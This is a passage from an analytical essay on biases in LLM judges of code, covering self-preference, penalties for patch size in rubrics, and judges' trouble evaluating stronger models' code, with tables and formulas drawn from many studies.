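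The notes swayed the GPT judge less, and their effect was largest on difficult pairs. Calling the correct program a refined revision raised the judge's accuracy from 96.9% to 97.5% on easy code-generation pairs and from 60.2% to 75.0% on hard ones. To save money, Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only with the correct answer first. The gain therefore reflects a greater tendency to choose the described program, and accuracy would probably fall if the note described the wrong one.

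Zhao and colleagues write that such notes can change how models rank. Their results show this only for the models acting as judges, because they did not rank the models that wrote the code. With no note and the correct program first, Qwen3-4B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-Coder-3B (67.5% to 61.0%). With the note about the expert handbook, it was less accurate (71.7% to 78.1%). Even this comparison is shaky, because Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs overall.

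These notes cannot explain the Faros and DevBench results, because neither judge was told who wrote the code. The study is relevant here mainly because it found that judges rely on other cues when they struggle to tell which program works. For a blind judge, the only other cue is the code's appearance.

### Judges that favor their own output

Researchers have studied one such preference in detail, called self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers over equally good answers from others. It is hard to measure because when a strong model prefers its own answers, those answers may be better.

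Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one, whichever order the two came in. They subtracted from this the rate at which the model chose a given answer when other models had written both.

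LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of these comparisons, 30.7 points above its baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 22.6 points above its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19.3% of the time, 22.9 points below its baseline. In all, eight models favored themselves, nine favored others, and three were close to neutral.

So self-preference is far from universal, and some judges would lower their own model's rank. Only three of the study's 100 requests involved code, so it provides little evidence about code. Its measure also cannot distinguish a judge's preference for its own work from a preference for a style it happens to share. The baseline averages over the other models' answers in both directions, so the judge's preferences among their styles cancel out. A judge that prefers bulleted answers, and writes them, would count as favoring itself. The distinction hardly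 matters for ranking, since either preference produces an author offset.

Tasks with known answers provide a more reliable way to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks covered mathematics, factual questions and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with tests. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

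Most self-preference in strong models was justified. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer on the Python and factual tasks, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. But on the Python tasks, when their own program was wrong and the other was right, they still chose their own roughly 50% to 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues called this harmful self-preference and found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

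A judge that has just failed a problem may choose its own wrong program because it can't recognize a correct solution, not because it favors its own work. It might then make the same mistake whoever wrote the wrong program. Judges often accept wrong code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges on Java and Python functions, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, accepted half of the incorrect functions.

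In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control. They kept the problem and the correct rival answer, but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, its errors come from failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. Self-preference is only the extent to which it picks its own wrong answer more often than the replacement.

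| Judge on the Python tasks | Average probability of voting for its own wrong program | Excess over other models' wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 points |

With this control, Roytburg and colleagues found that about 90% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, across all their datasets, came from judges' general difficulty with the questions. On the Python tasks, seven of 11 judges still showed a statistically significant excess of 1.0 to 10.3 points. The samples were small, with 45 problems for Qwen2.5-72B, and two wrong programs can be wrong to different degrees. Still, the overall findings held when the researchers used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own.

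This is the best evidence that judges of code favor their own work. The effect is modest, but it could matter in a close comparison. If a ten-point excess in pairwise votes carried over to scores, it would exceed the 0.08 needed to reverse the order in the first section's invented example.

Researchers disagree about whether the problem grows as models improve. In the Python results above, the three largest excesses belong to large models, and Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were often no less biased. On general text, however, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' votes with those of independent reference judges and found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones.

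Self-preference in the strict sense also fits the known reversals poorly. In DevBench, a Google judge placed models from Mistral and Meta above one from OpenAI. In Faros' comparison of harnesses, the same model gained or lost 0.21 depending on the software around it, which a preference for particular models would not predict. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, telling the GPT judge that a program came from its own family changed its accuracy on code generation by less than 0.1 points.

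### Do judges favor predictable code?

A broader version of the idea could cover those cases. A judge might favor any text that it finds predictable, which would usually include its own writing but might also include another model's.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens,

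perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower values mean more predictable text.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed this mechanism in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024). They measured self-preference in eight models and found that judges tended to give higher ratings to text with lower perplexity. A judge would then favor its own answers without having to recognize them.

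Later work on general text suggests that predictability only partly explains judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had judges compare answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favored an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

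Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the wording of answers to make them harder for a judge to recognize. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed more of the stylistic differences. They suggest that judges can recognize their own answers at several levels, including the meaning. That would fit Faros' failure to find any single feature that explained its offset. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own control, the self-preference disappeared in two of the three models.

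None of these studies measured perplexity on code, so the mechanism remains unproven there. Moon and colleagues found that judges accepted more programs after the variables were given random names. That is evidence against the mechanism only if the new names raised the programs' perplexity, which nobody has checked. A random name is hard to predict the first time it appears, but after that the judge can predict most of its letters by copying, so a long name used many times could even lower a program's average perplexity.

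Faros' data could help settle whether familiarity drives the offsets. If it does, the perplexity the judge assigns to a patch should predict its score among patches that fail the same tests, and a judge from a different model family should overrate different authors. Faros has tried two judge models but did not report whether the same models and harnesses came out ahead with both.

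## Second explanation: judges mark down larger and more ambitious patches

A stronger model might lose points because it attempts a more extensive fix. Given a bug report, it may trace the fault to a shared function, correct it there, update the code that calls the function and handle related cases that the report didn't mention. A weaker model may change only the line that crashed. If the judge deducts points for the additional changes, the better patch can get the lower score.

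A deduction for larger patches could affect a model's passing patches as well as its failed ones, so the first section's threshold for extra credit across all patches applies. The weaker model B overtakes the stronger model A when the judge deducts over (pA − pB)·(a − b) more from each of A's patches than from each of B's. This threshold is the gap between the models' pass rates times the gap between the scores of passing and failed patches. For Faros' 33% and 16% solvers, it is 0.017 if the score gap is 0.10 and about 0.043 if the score gap is 0.25, so a small difference in deductions would be enough. But the explanation works only if stronger models write broader patches and judges penalize breadth even when the extra work is useful.

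### How a checklist can favor the narrow patch

The rubric method that Raghavendra and colleagues developed shows how this could happen. It calls for 13 to 26 checklist items under the four headings mentioned earlier:

- File change (4 to 8 items): whether the edits are small, local and sufficient.
- Spec alignment (3 to 6 items): whether the patch meets the requirements in the task description.
- Integrity (3 to 6 items): whether it avoids cheating and needless disruption, such as weakened tests, broad refactoring or mass renaming.
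- Runtime (3 to 6 items): whether the code should behave as intended when it runs.

A patch's score is the weight of the rubric items it meets divided by the total weight of all items. Under the file change heading, which can have the most items, Raghavendra and colleagues instruct the rubric writer to "reward minimal, reversible diffs."

In an invented example, a shop's invoice export crashes when a customer has no postal address. The bug is in an address function that the label printer also uses. Model A fixes that function and updates both callers, and its patch passes the tests. In the invoice code, Model B adds an error handler that skips any customer without an address. The crash stops, but those customers' invoices are missing from the export, so the tests fail.

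| Rubric item | Weight | A: broad and correct | B: narrow and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits only the invoice file | 3 | No | Yes |
| Leaves the shared address function unchanged | 2 | No | Yes |
| Adds no more than ten lines | 1 | No | Yes |
| The export no longer crashes | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Every customer's invoice appears in the export | 2 | Yes | No |
| Labels print correctly for the same customers | 2 | Yes | No |
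| Leaves existing tests unchanged | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 15 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 11/15 = 0.73 |

The judge has answered every item correctly, but the wrong patch scores higher because the checklist's author assumed that the repair belonged in the invoice file. A loses 6 points for scope, and B loses 4 for behavior. The patches would have tied if the author had given each of the two items that B fails a weight of 3.

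Real rubrics contain similar items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a rubric for a bug in Django, a Python web framework, and one item limited the changes to lines 1218–1230 of a single file. In another rubric, for the plotting library Matplotlib, six of the 22 items concerned scope, and one ruled out any change to the parent class whose method raised the error. Fixing the parent class might have protected other code that relies on it, but the patch would have lost points.

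### Correct patches do lose points for scope

On SWE-bench Verified, patches that pass the tests get nearly full marks on spec alignment and integrity but lose some marks on file change. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, Scale AI, 2026) attributes these losses to edits that are broader than the task requires.

The developers' own fixes also lose points, even though all of them pass the tests. They averaged 0.82 on Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and only 0.67 on the smaller Qwen3-32B's. They repeatedly lost points on file change, because the rubrics could be stricter about where to edit than the original developer had been. So at least some of these deductions are undeserved.

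Scope items are still useful, because failed patches score even lower on file change than passing ones. A model that misunderstands a bug often edits the wrong places, so removing every scope item might make the judge worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones.

Rubrics can also penalize a patch for doing too little. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 used the reference patch and the tests to sort the rubric's complaints on 100 tasks, and judged 54% of them useful and 46% not. The largest useful categories were missed root causes (17.5%) and missing edge cases (15.1%). These complaints favor the model that makes the deeper repair. The complaints judged not useful included demands for one particular solution where several would work, and duplicates of other items.

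The 54% figure is uncertain because GPT-5 was also the judge that made the complaints, although it had not seen the reference patch when it made them.

The Matplotlib rubric showed both tendencies. The bug was a crash when saving a figure with a smaller plot, or inset, inside it. Qwen3-32B stopped the crash by returning an empty box of zero size, which passed the tests but left the inset out of the layout. The rubric had items on the inset's position and size, so the patch scored low. A repair to the parent class would also have lost points under this rubric.

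A rubric judge in *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge* also rejected shallow repairs. It rejected 219 of the 504 patches that passed the tests reproducing a bug, and one of the main reasons was that patches did not address the root cause. Some rejections were mistakes, including five in which the judge cited compilation errors even though the patches had compiled and passed the tests.

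### What happens when useless code makes a patch larger

Faros's experiment of adding logging and error handling to failed patches also tested the effect of patch size. Faros had a frontier model add about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five professional-sounding comments to each of 149 failed Python patches. Faros checked 937 insertions mechanically to confirm that the original, broken logic had not changed.

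The average score dropped by 0.05, with the largest losses on items about scope. Unchanged patches got nearly the same scores when the judge graded them again, so the additions caused the drop. The drop was 0.07 in TypeScript and JavaScript and 0.03 in Go, and larger additions lowered scores more.

A loss of 0.05 exceeds both thresholds for the 33% and 16% solvers. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the number of additions, so that about 18 cause a loss of 0.05, and that it applies equally to passing patches. The stronger model would then fall behind if its patches averaged roughly six more such additions than the weaker model's, or about 15 more with the wider gap between passing and failed scores.

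However, Faros added code that did nothing for the task. A reviewer could reasonably mark that down, and a judge that does so might still reward an extra fix to a caller or an edge case. The experiment therefore shows that this judge penalizes padding, but not that it penalizes more ambitious patches. It also covered only failed patches, so it gives no direct evidence about correct ones.

Padding may nevertheless explain part of a result that Faros attributed to style, the 0.21 gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures in the Agentless and SWE-agent harnesses. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, measured successful patches from public submissions that pair the same model with each harness:

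| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in | Tasks solved, of 500 | Average size relative to the developer's patch | Solutions with leftover test or reproduction edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 1.2 times | 0 |
| SWE-agent | 168 | 11.1 times | 136 |

If SWE-agent's failed patches contained similar leftovers, a judge that scored scope would have had good reason to mark them down, regardless of their coding style. Small fixes probably inflate the average of 11.1, since adding a 60-line test script to a two-line repair makes the patch 31 times as large. Luo and colleagues also counted only successful patches, whereas Faros scored failures.

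Agentless's higher solve rate also fits the earlier suggestion that its failures were closer to working. In this comparison, Agentless was the stronger system and wrote the smaller patches, so a penalty for size would have widened its lead.

### Long explanations, long code and broad changes

AI judges could mark down larger patches even though many studies have found that they favor longer answers. A response can be long because it explains a lot, because its code is wordy, or because it changes many parts of a project, and judges may treat these differently.

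The evidence on explanations comes mostly from chat. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges with developers who had chosen between two AI responses. Its method, TRACE, uses a separate model to record which response does better on each quality, such as robustness or brevity. TRACE then fits one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compares the weight of each quality across these models.

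In chat, judges gave more weight to detailed code explanations than developers did, even though the judges' prompt told them to ignore length. The difference was statistically significant for four judges, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Mittal and colleagues describe this as a preference for longer explanations, but they scored explanations on clarity and detail, not word count.

This preference can have little effect when a judge sees only a patch, because the closest thing to an explanation in a patch is a code comment. Faros found that adding comments alone hardly changed its scores.

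On code edits, TRACE suggests the opposite. Judges gave less weight than developers to clear, explicit code, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that the judges mainly checked whether the model had made the requested change correctly and minimally. Developers seemed to welcome an edit that also improved the code around it. A judge might therefore mark down a model for tidying that its users would like. This reading is tentative because one judge, Skywork Critic, gave clarity more weight than developers did, and none of the 35 significant differences across the three settings concerned brevity itself.

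The preference for length also varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference and positive scores favor the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40. GPT-4o was near zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer, at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five chose it 88% to 100% of the time, so they could recognize useful extra content, at least in prose.

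Results on the effect of code length itself conflict. Moon and colleagues found that adding one unused function to a Python program made GPT-4o less likely to accept it. But when they lengthened programs further with meaningless code, a judge could become more likely to accept wrong ones.

Faros' additions were also useless, but they lowered scores. As with comments, the difference most likely comes from what the judges were asked, since they penalize size only if the checklist has items on scope. Li's judges decided only whether a patch fixed the reported bug, and they were more lenient toward failed patches from stronger submissions.

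If that is right, the penalty comes mainly from the rubric rather than from bias in the judge model. Anyone with stored item-by-item answers could easily check this by removing the scope items, recalculating the scores and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

### Do stronger models write larger patches?

Even a harsh penalty for size can reverse the ranking only if stronger models write larger patches than weaker ones. The best evidence that they do comes from Luo and colleagues, who studied successful patches from 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025. On average, patches from the 12 top-ranked systems were 223% larger than the developers' fixes, while those from the 12 bottom-ranked systems were 118% larger.

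The averages overstate the difference in patch size. A random patch from the top group was larger than one from the bottom group only 17 percentage points more often than it was smaller (an effect size of 0.17). The systems also used different harnesses, and the line counts included tests and leftover scripts.

Luo and colleagues link the extra size to techniques that help systems solve more tasks, especially revising a patch repeatedly. Patches from systems that did this were on average 406% larger than the developers' patches, compared with 96% for systems that didn't. Instructions to keep changes small made little difference: patches averaged 209% larger than the developers' when designers gave such instructions and 191% larger when they gave no guidance.

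A more recent study, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026), ran 18 models in the same harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, and compared 6,728 successful patches with the developers' own. It also separated code from tests. The table covers seven of the models.

| Model | Solve rate | Lines of code changed, relative to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.82 |
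| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.2% | 1.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.0% | 1.15 |

The strongest model changed less code than the developers, and the weakest changed more. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between solve rate and relative code size was only about +0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. Gemini's Flash models wrote the most code at every level of ability, so the company that made a model predicts its patch size better than the model's strength does.

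Smaller comparisons are just as mixed. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) compared later models with earlier ones that solved fewer tasks, on tasks that both had solved. Claude Opus 4.6 changed a median of three lines, compared with six for Sonnet 4, but DeepSeek V3.2 changed 6.5, compared with four for R1. In web development, *WebCompass* (2026) found that Claude Opus wrote edits about three times as large as those of Gemini models, though quality differed only modestly. Repairs were small for every model, with medians of 16 to 19 lines.

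When test files are included, the median model in the study by Goel and colleagues changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, mostly because it added tests. Some models add far more tests than others. Goel and colleagues divided patches into separate blocks of changes and found that the benchmark's tests depended on 85% of the average Sonnet 5.5 patch but only 27% of the average GPT-6.1 Sol patch. They attribute most differences like this to how many tests each model writes.

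GPT-6.1 Sol solved slightly more tasks than Sonnet 5.5, 79.4% against 76.4%. If passing patches score 0.25 higher than failed ones, an extra deduction of more than 0.0075 from each of GPT-6.1 Sol's patches would reverse the models' ranking. It is unclear whether a rubric judge would make that deduction for added tests. One of Raghavendra and colleagues' sample rubrics gives credit for a new test.

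### Thorough work and excess code

You can't tell from line counts whether extra code is useful, so Goel and colleagues removed each block of a successful patch in turn and reran the benchmark's tests. They classed a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of a model's code that the tests needed had no clear relation to its solve rate (rank correlation −0.10). On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more code that the tests did not need. A penalty for breadth is therefore more likely to hurt stronger models on large features than on small bug fixes, and Faros found its reversed pair on feature tasks.

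Some of this "unneeded" code is useful. On SWE-bench Verified, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts that compared the program's behavior with each block, without it, and with the developer's patch. Of the 3,559 unneeded blocks they checked, 35.5% made the program behave as the developer's patch did in situations that the tests never covered. Another 44.6% changed the program's behavior in ways that the developer's patch did not. This suggests that about a third of the extra code was thorough work and a larger share was overreach. Goel and colleagues did not report this breakdown for DeepSWE, where it would matter most.

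Judges notice breadth in correct patches. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 explain why some successful patches were longer than the developer's. Their explanations cited scope creep in 50% to 65% of these patches and overly defensive code in 20% to 30%. A rubric judge would probably deduct points for many of the same patches. But a judge might also apply these labels to a repair to a second caller or a check for a rare input, and we can't tell from either label whether the project needed the change.

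This evidence does not firmly tie patch size to the measured reversals. Faros did not publish the sizes of the 33% and 16% solvers' patches. The models that its judge overrated tended to touch more files (a correlation of +0.36), whereas a penalty for breadth would lead us to expect fewer, although the number of models was small. In DevBench, the models only filled in code at the cursor, so a penalty for changing too many parts of a project cannot explain that reversal.

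No published study appears to have tested whether judges penalize useful extra code while holding the test results fixed. Goel and colleagues' method could be used to test this. An evaluator could take a successful patch, remove a block that matches the developer's behavior but isn't needed to pass the tests, and have a rubric judge score both versions. Both would pass the tests, and the longer one would handle more cases correctly. If the shorter version regularly scored higher, the judge would be penalizing thorough work.

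## Third explanation: judges cannot follow a stronger model's code

A judge that could not have solved a task may also be unable to tell whether another model's solution works. Two models' solve rates differ because of the tasks that only one of them solves, and those tend to be hard. A weak judge is therefore least reliable on the tasks that give the stronger model its higher solve rate.

This hurts the stronger model if the judge rejects correct code that it can't follow, since a (the mean score on passing patches) then falls. If the judge instead assumes that code it can't follow is correct, b (the mean score on failed patches) rises and the model gains.

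### Solving a task and judging it

Judges often check a solution by working out one of their own. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o write and judge solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 verbal reasoning problems, but no coding tasks. A judge read a problem and a worked solution, reasoned in writing, and then accepted or rejected the solution. In 39% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its own attempt contained a mistake. Judges accepted more of the correct solutions as problems got easier, but their success at catching wrong ones followed no clear trend.

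Models that solved more problems were generally better judges, though the link varied with difficulty. On problems that solution authors solved in 40% to 50% of attempts, judging accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own solving ability. On hard problems, which solution authors solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, better solvers were only slightly better judges. Their accuracy leveled off at about 65% in mathematics and was below 50% in verbal reasoning. This measure weights correct and wrong solutions equally, so guessing gives 50%.

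Judges of code may face the same difficulty. Jiang and colleagues told the judges without special training in evaluation to write their own answer before comparing two programs. If one of these judges couldn't solve the problem, it would compare both programs with its own wrong answer.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) found in *CodeJudge-Eval* that a model could write a correct program and still misjudge another program for the same problem. In the easiest version of their test, judges said whether a program was correct, failed to compile or had some other error. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 81%. Current models are much better at this, but solving and judging remain separate skills.

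### Accuracy by author in CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, CodeJudgeBench, seems to support the idea that judges cannot follow strong models' code. It sorts its 5,352 pairs into easy, medium and hard. On the hard code-generation pairs, 21 of the 26 judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly on 62% of these pairs and 99% of the easy ones. These figures come from the 2025 version. The version they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 also has 26 judges and adds tests with changed variable names and misleading comments.

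Judges score low on hard pairs partly because Jiang and colleagues defined difficulty by how many of the top judges got a pair wrong. Five judges guessing at random would average only 31% on the pairs that at most two of them got right, even if all the pairs were equally difficult.

Selection probably does not explain everything. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was among the weakest judges, so it was presumably not used to set the difficulty levels. Its accuracy still fell from 65% on easy code-generation pairs to 43% on hard ones. If its mistakes had been unrelated to those of the top judges, its accuracy would have been about the same on both sets. Some wrong programs apparently look better than the correct ones to many judges.

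The choice of problems may also help explain why judges were more accurate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's programs (79%) than on Gemini 2.5 Pro's (62%). For each model that wrote programs, Jiang and colleagues kept only the problems it solved on some attempts and failed on others. This excludes easy problems that a strong model solves every time, so the problems left for stronger models tend to be harder.

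The share of hard pairs varied widely between authors:

| Author of both programs | Code-generation pairs | Share classed as hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 325 | 22% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 200 | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 285 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 389 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 430 | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 218 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256 | 53% |

More capable Gemini models have a larger share of hard pairs, and both Claude 4 models have a larger share than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This fits the idea that strong models' code is hard to judge, but the choice of problems could produce the same pattern. The strength of the model that wrote the code is not the only influence, since Flash-Lite, the lightest Gemini model, has a larger share than Claude 4 Opus.

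CodeJudgeBench also doesn't measure how judges rank models against each other, because both programs in a pair come from the same model. An accuracy of 62% means the judge has trouble separating Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct programs from its wrong ones, so a and b are close together. The judge might be accepting nearly all of the programs, which would inflate Gemini's score, or rejecting nearly all of them, which would lower it.

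### Weak judges may flatter strong authors

Zhou and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately and compared authors on the same problems. To see how often judges accepted correct answers, they used only problems that every author had solved at least once. For wrong answers, they used only problems that every author had failed at least once.

As the models writing the answers got stronger, judges accepted a slightly larger share of the correct answers and a much larger share of the wrong ones. The judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge, so a preference for models from the judge's own family cannot be the main cause. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models more often made one early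 mistake and reasoned consistently from it, which made the solution look sound.

The effect on a ranking follows from the first section's formula. If A is the stronger model and B the weaker, the difference between their expected scores is

S(A) − S(B) = (pA − pB)·(aB − bB) + pA·(aA − aB) + (1 − pA)·(bA − bB).

The first term is A's lead if the judge treats both models' work alike. The second is A's gain if the judge accepts more of its correct answers, and the third is its gain if the judge accepts more of its wrong answers. All three are positive in Zhou and colleagues' results.

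Suppose A solves 60% of problems and B solves 50%. The judge accepts 83% of A's wrong answers and 32% of B's, which are Qwen2.5-72B's rates for the two authors above. If it also accepts 95% of A's correct answers and 90% of B's (assumed figures), A's expected score is 90% and B's is 61%, so A's real lead of 10 points becomes 29. A judge with only this weakness would exaggerate the stronger model's lead and could not reverse it.

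Li's results on code point the same way, since judges accepted failed patches from the stronger submissions 21 to 26 percentage points more often.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had older or smaller models review patches by GPT-5.4. The most common fault was an omission, such as a missing check. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to make Django reject values other than true and false. It added a check that looked right but still accepted the number 1, because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

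Reviewers who saw only the patch usually missed omissions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine patches with omissions in a trial set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of omissions. These reviewers accepted nearly every patch, so they rejected almost no correct ones.

A judge that can't tell whether code works may be lenient with one prompt and harsh with another. When Guo and colleagues added an organized but unchecked summary of what the patch might have missed, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches in the trial set but also 86% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, a model with a ten-point lead in solve rate would lead by only about half a point in acceptance rate.

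For the stronger model, A, to rank below the weaker model, B, the judge must reject enough of A's correct patches to cancel its other advantages. In an example where A again solves 60% of tasks and B solves 50%, a yes/no judge accepts 90% of B's correct patches and 50% of its failed ones. If the judge also accepts 50% of A's failed patches, A ranks below B once the judge accepts less than 83% of A's correct patches. If the judge accepts A's failed patches 21 percentage points more often than B's, the low end of Li's range, that threshold drops to about 69%.

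### How often judges reject correct code

Jin and Chen first reported in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) that models often reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), they asked models whether short Python programs met written requirements. On average, the models rejected 42% of correct programs when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 61% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag calculated these averages in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) and repeated the study with six newer models, most of them small.

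Farrag removed programs with unreliable labels and added Java versions of some tasks, which left 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. The new judges rejected these shares of the correct programs:

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% |
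| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% |

The judges accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt.

Many of the "false" rejects turned out to be right. Farrag found that 79 of the 424 supposedly correct programs failed on some valid input. With corrected labels, the average false-reject rate was 3.7% when judges gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also gave an explanation and fix. These rates may be slightly low, because the search for defects focused on programs that a judge had rejected. They are far below Jin and Chen's, but the corrected labels account for only part of the difference, since the newer judges' rates were already lower under the original scoring, at 15% and 20%.

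The problem can be much worse in less common languages. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 judges on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each of the 114 pairs in the test had one module that passed its simulation and one that failed, and the judges saw one module at a time.

The 12 judges' false-reject rates ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, so most judges erred mainly by rejecting correct modules.

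This strictness seems to contradict the leniency that Guo and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the studies used different kinds of wrong code. Most of Mahmud's buggy modules came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models, and most of Farrag's buggy programs contained planted defects. If stronger models make subtler mistakes, as Zhou and colleagues found outside code, a judge could be strict with these bugs and lenient with GPT-5.4's. Mahmud also saw a smaller effect of this kind on 42 circuit designs, where the judges missed 28 of 504 real bugs from language models but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs made by changing one operator. Task size also matters, since Guo and colleagues used patches to large projects and the other two studies used self-contained programs.

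Neither Farrag nor Mahmud compared correct code from stronger and weaker models. A high false-reject rate causes a reversal only if judges reject the stronger model's correct code much more often than the weaker model's.

### Correct but unusual code

A judge might mark down the stronger model's code more than the weaker model's if the stronger model uses methods the judge doesn't know. Mahmud read the judges' rejections and found that judges repeatedly misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements about matters such as timing or reset style, and objected to legal but newer language features. Longer designs with several blocks drew the most rejections. Jin and Chen's list of reasons also includes invented requirements, along with excessive worry about edge cases and complaints about efficiency when the task never mentioned it.

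Outside code, *SLMJury* (2026) found that small judges sometimes rejected correct answers to competition mathematics problems because the notation or derivation was uncommon. But 60% to 65% of the errors by the three best judges were wrong answers accepted as correct.

Crupi and colleagues tested more directly whether a judge recognizes the same solution in another form. They took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo had accepted and rewrote them without changing their behavior, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or swapping two independent statements. GPT-4 Turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some verdicts would probably have changed even without a rewrite, because the researchers chose only functions that both models had accepted the first time.

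Crupi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 28% of all correct Java functions but 47% of the correct ones written by humans, so it must have rejected less than 28% of those written by models. They suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Such false rejections could place human code below model code in a ranking even when the human is the stronger author.

Task difficulty might also explain why judges rejected correct human code more often. The human solutions covered every task, while the models' correct solutions covered only the tasks they could solve. If judges more often reject correct code on hard tasks, human code would have a higher false-reject rate even if judges treated every author alike.

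A stronger model would face the same disadvantage, since it solves more hard tasks. To see whether this could reverse a ranking, suppose that the judge treats all authors alike on each task t, scoring correct patches aₜ on average and failed ones bₜ. The difference between the two models is then the average over all tasks of

(pA,ₜ − pB,ₜ)·(aₜ − bₜ),

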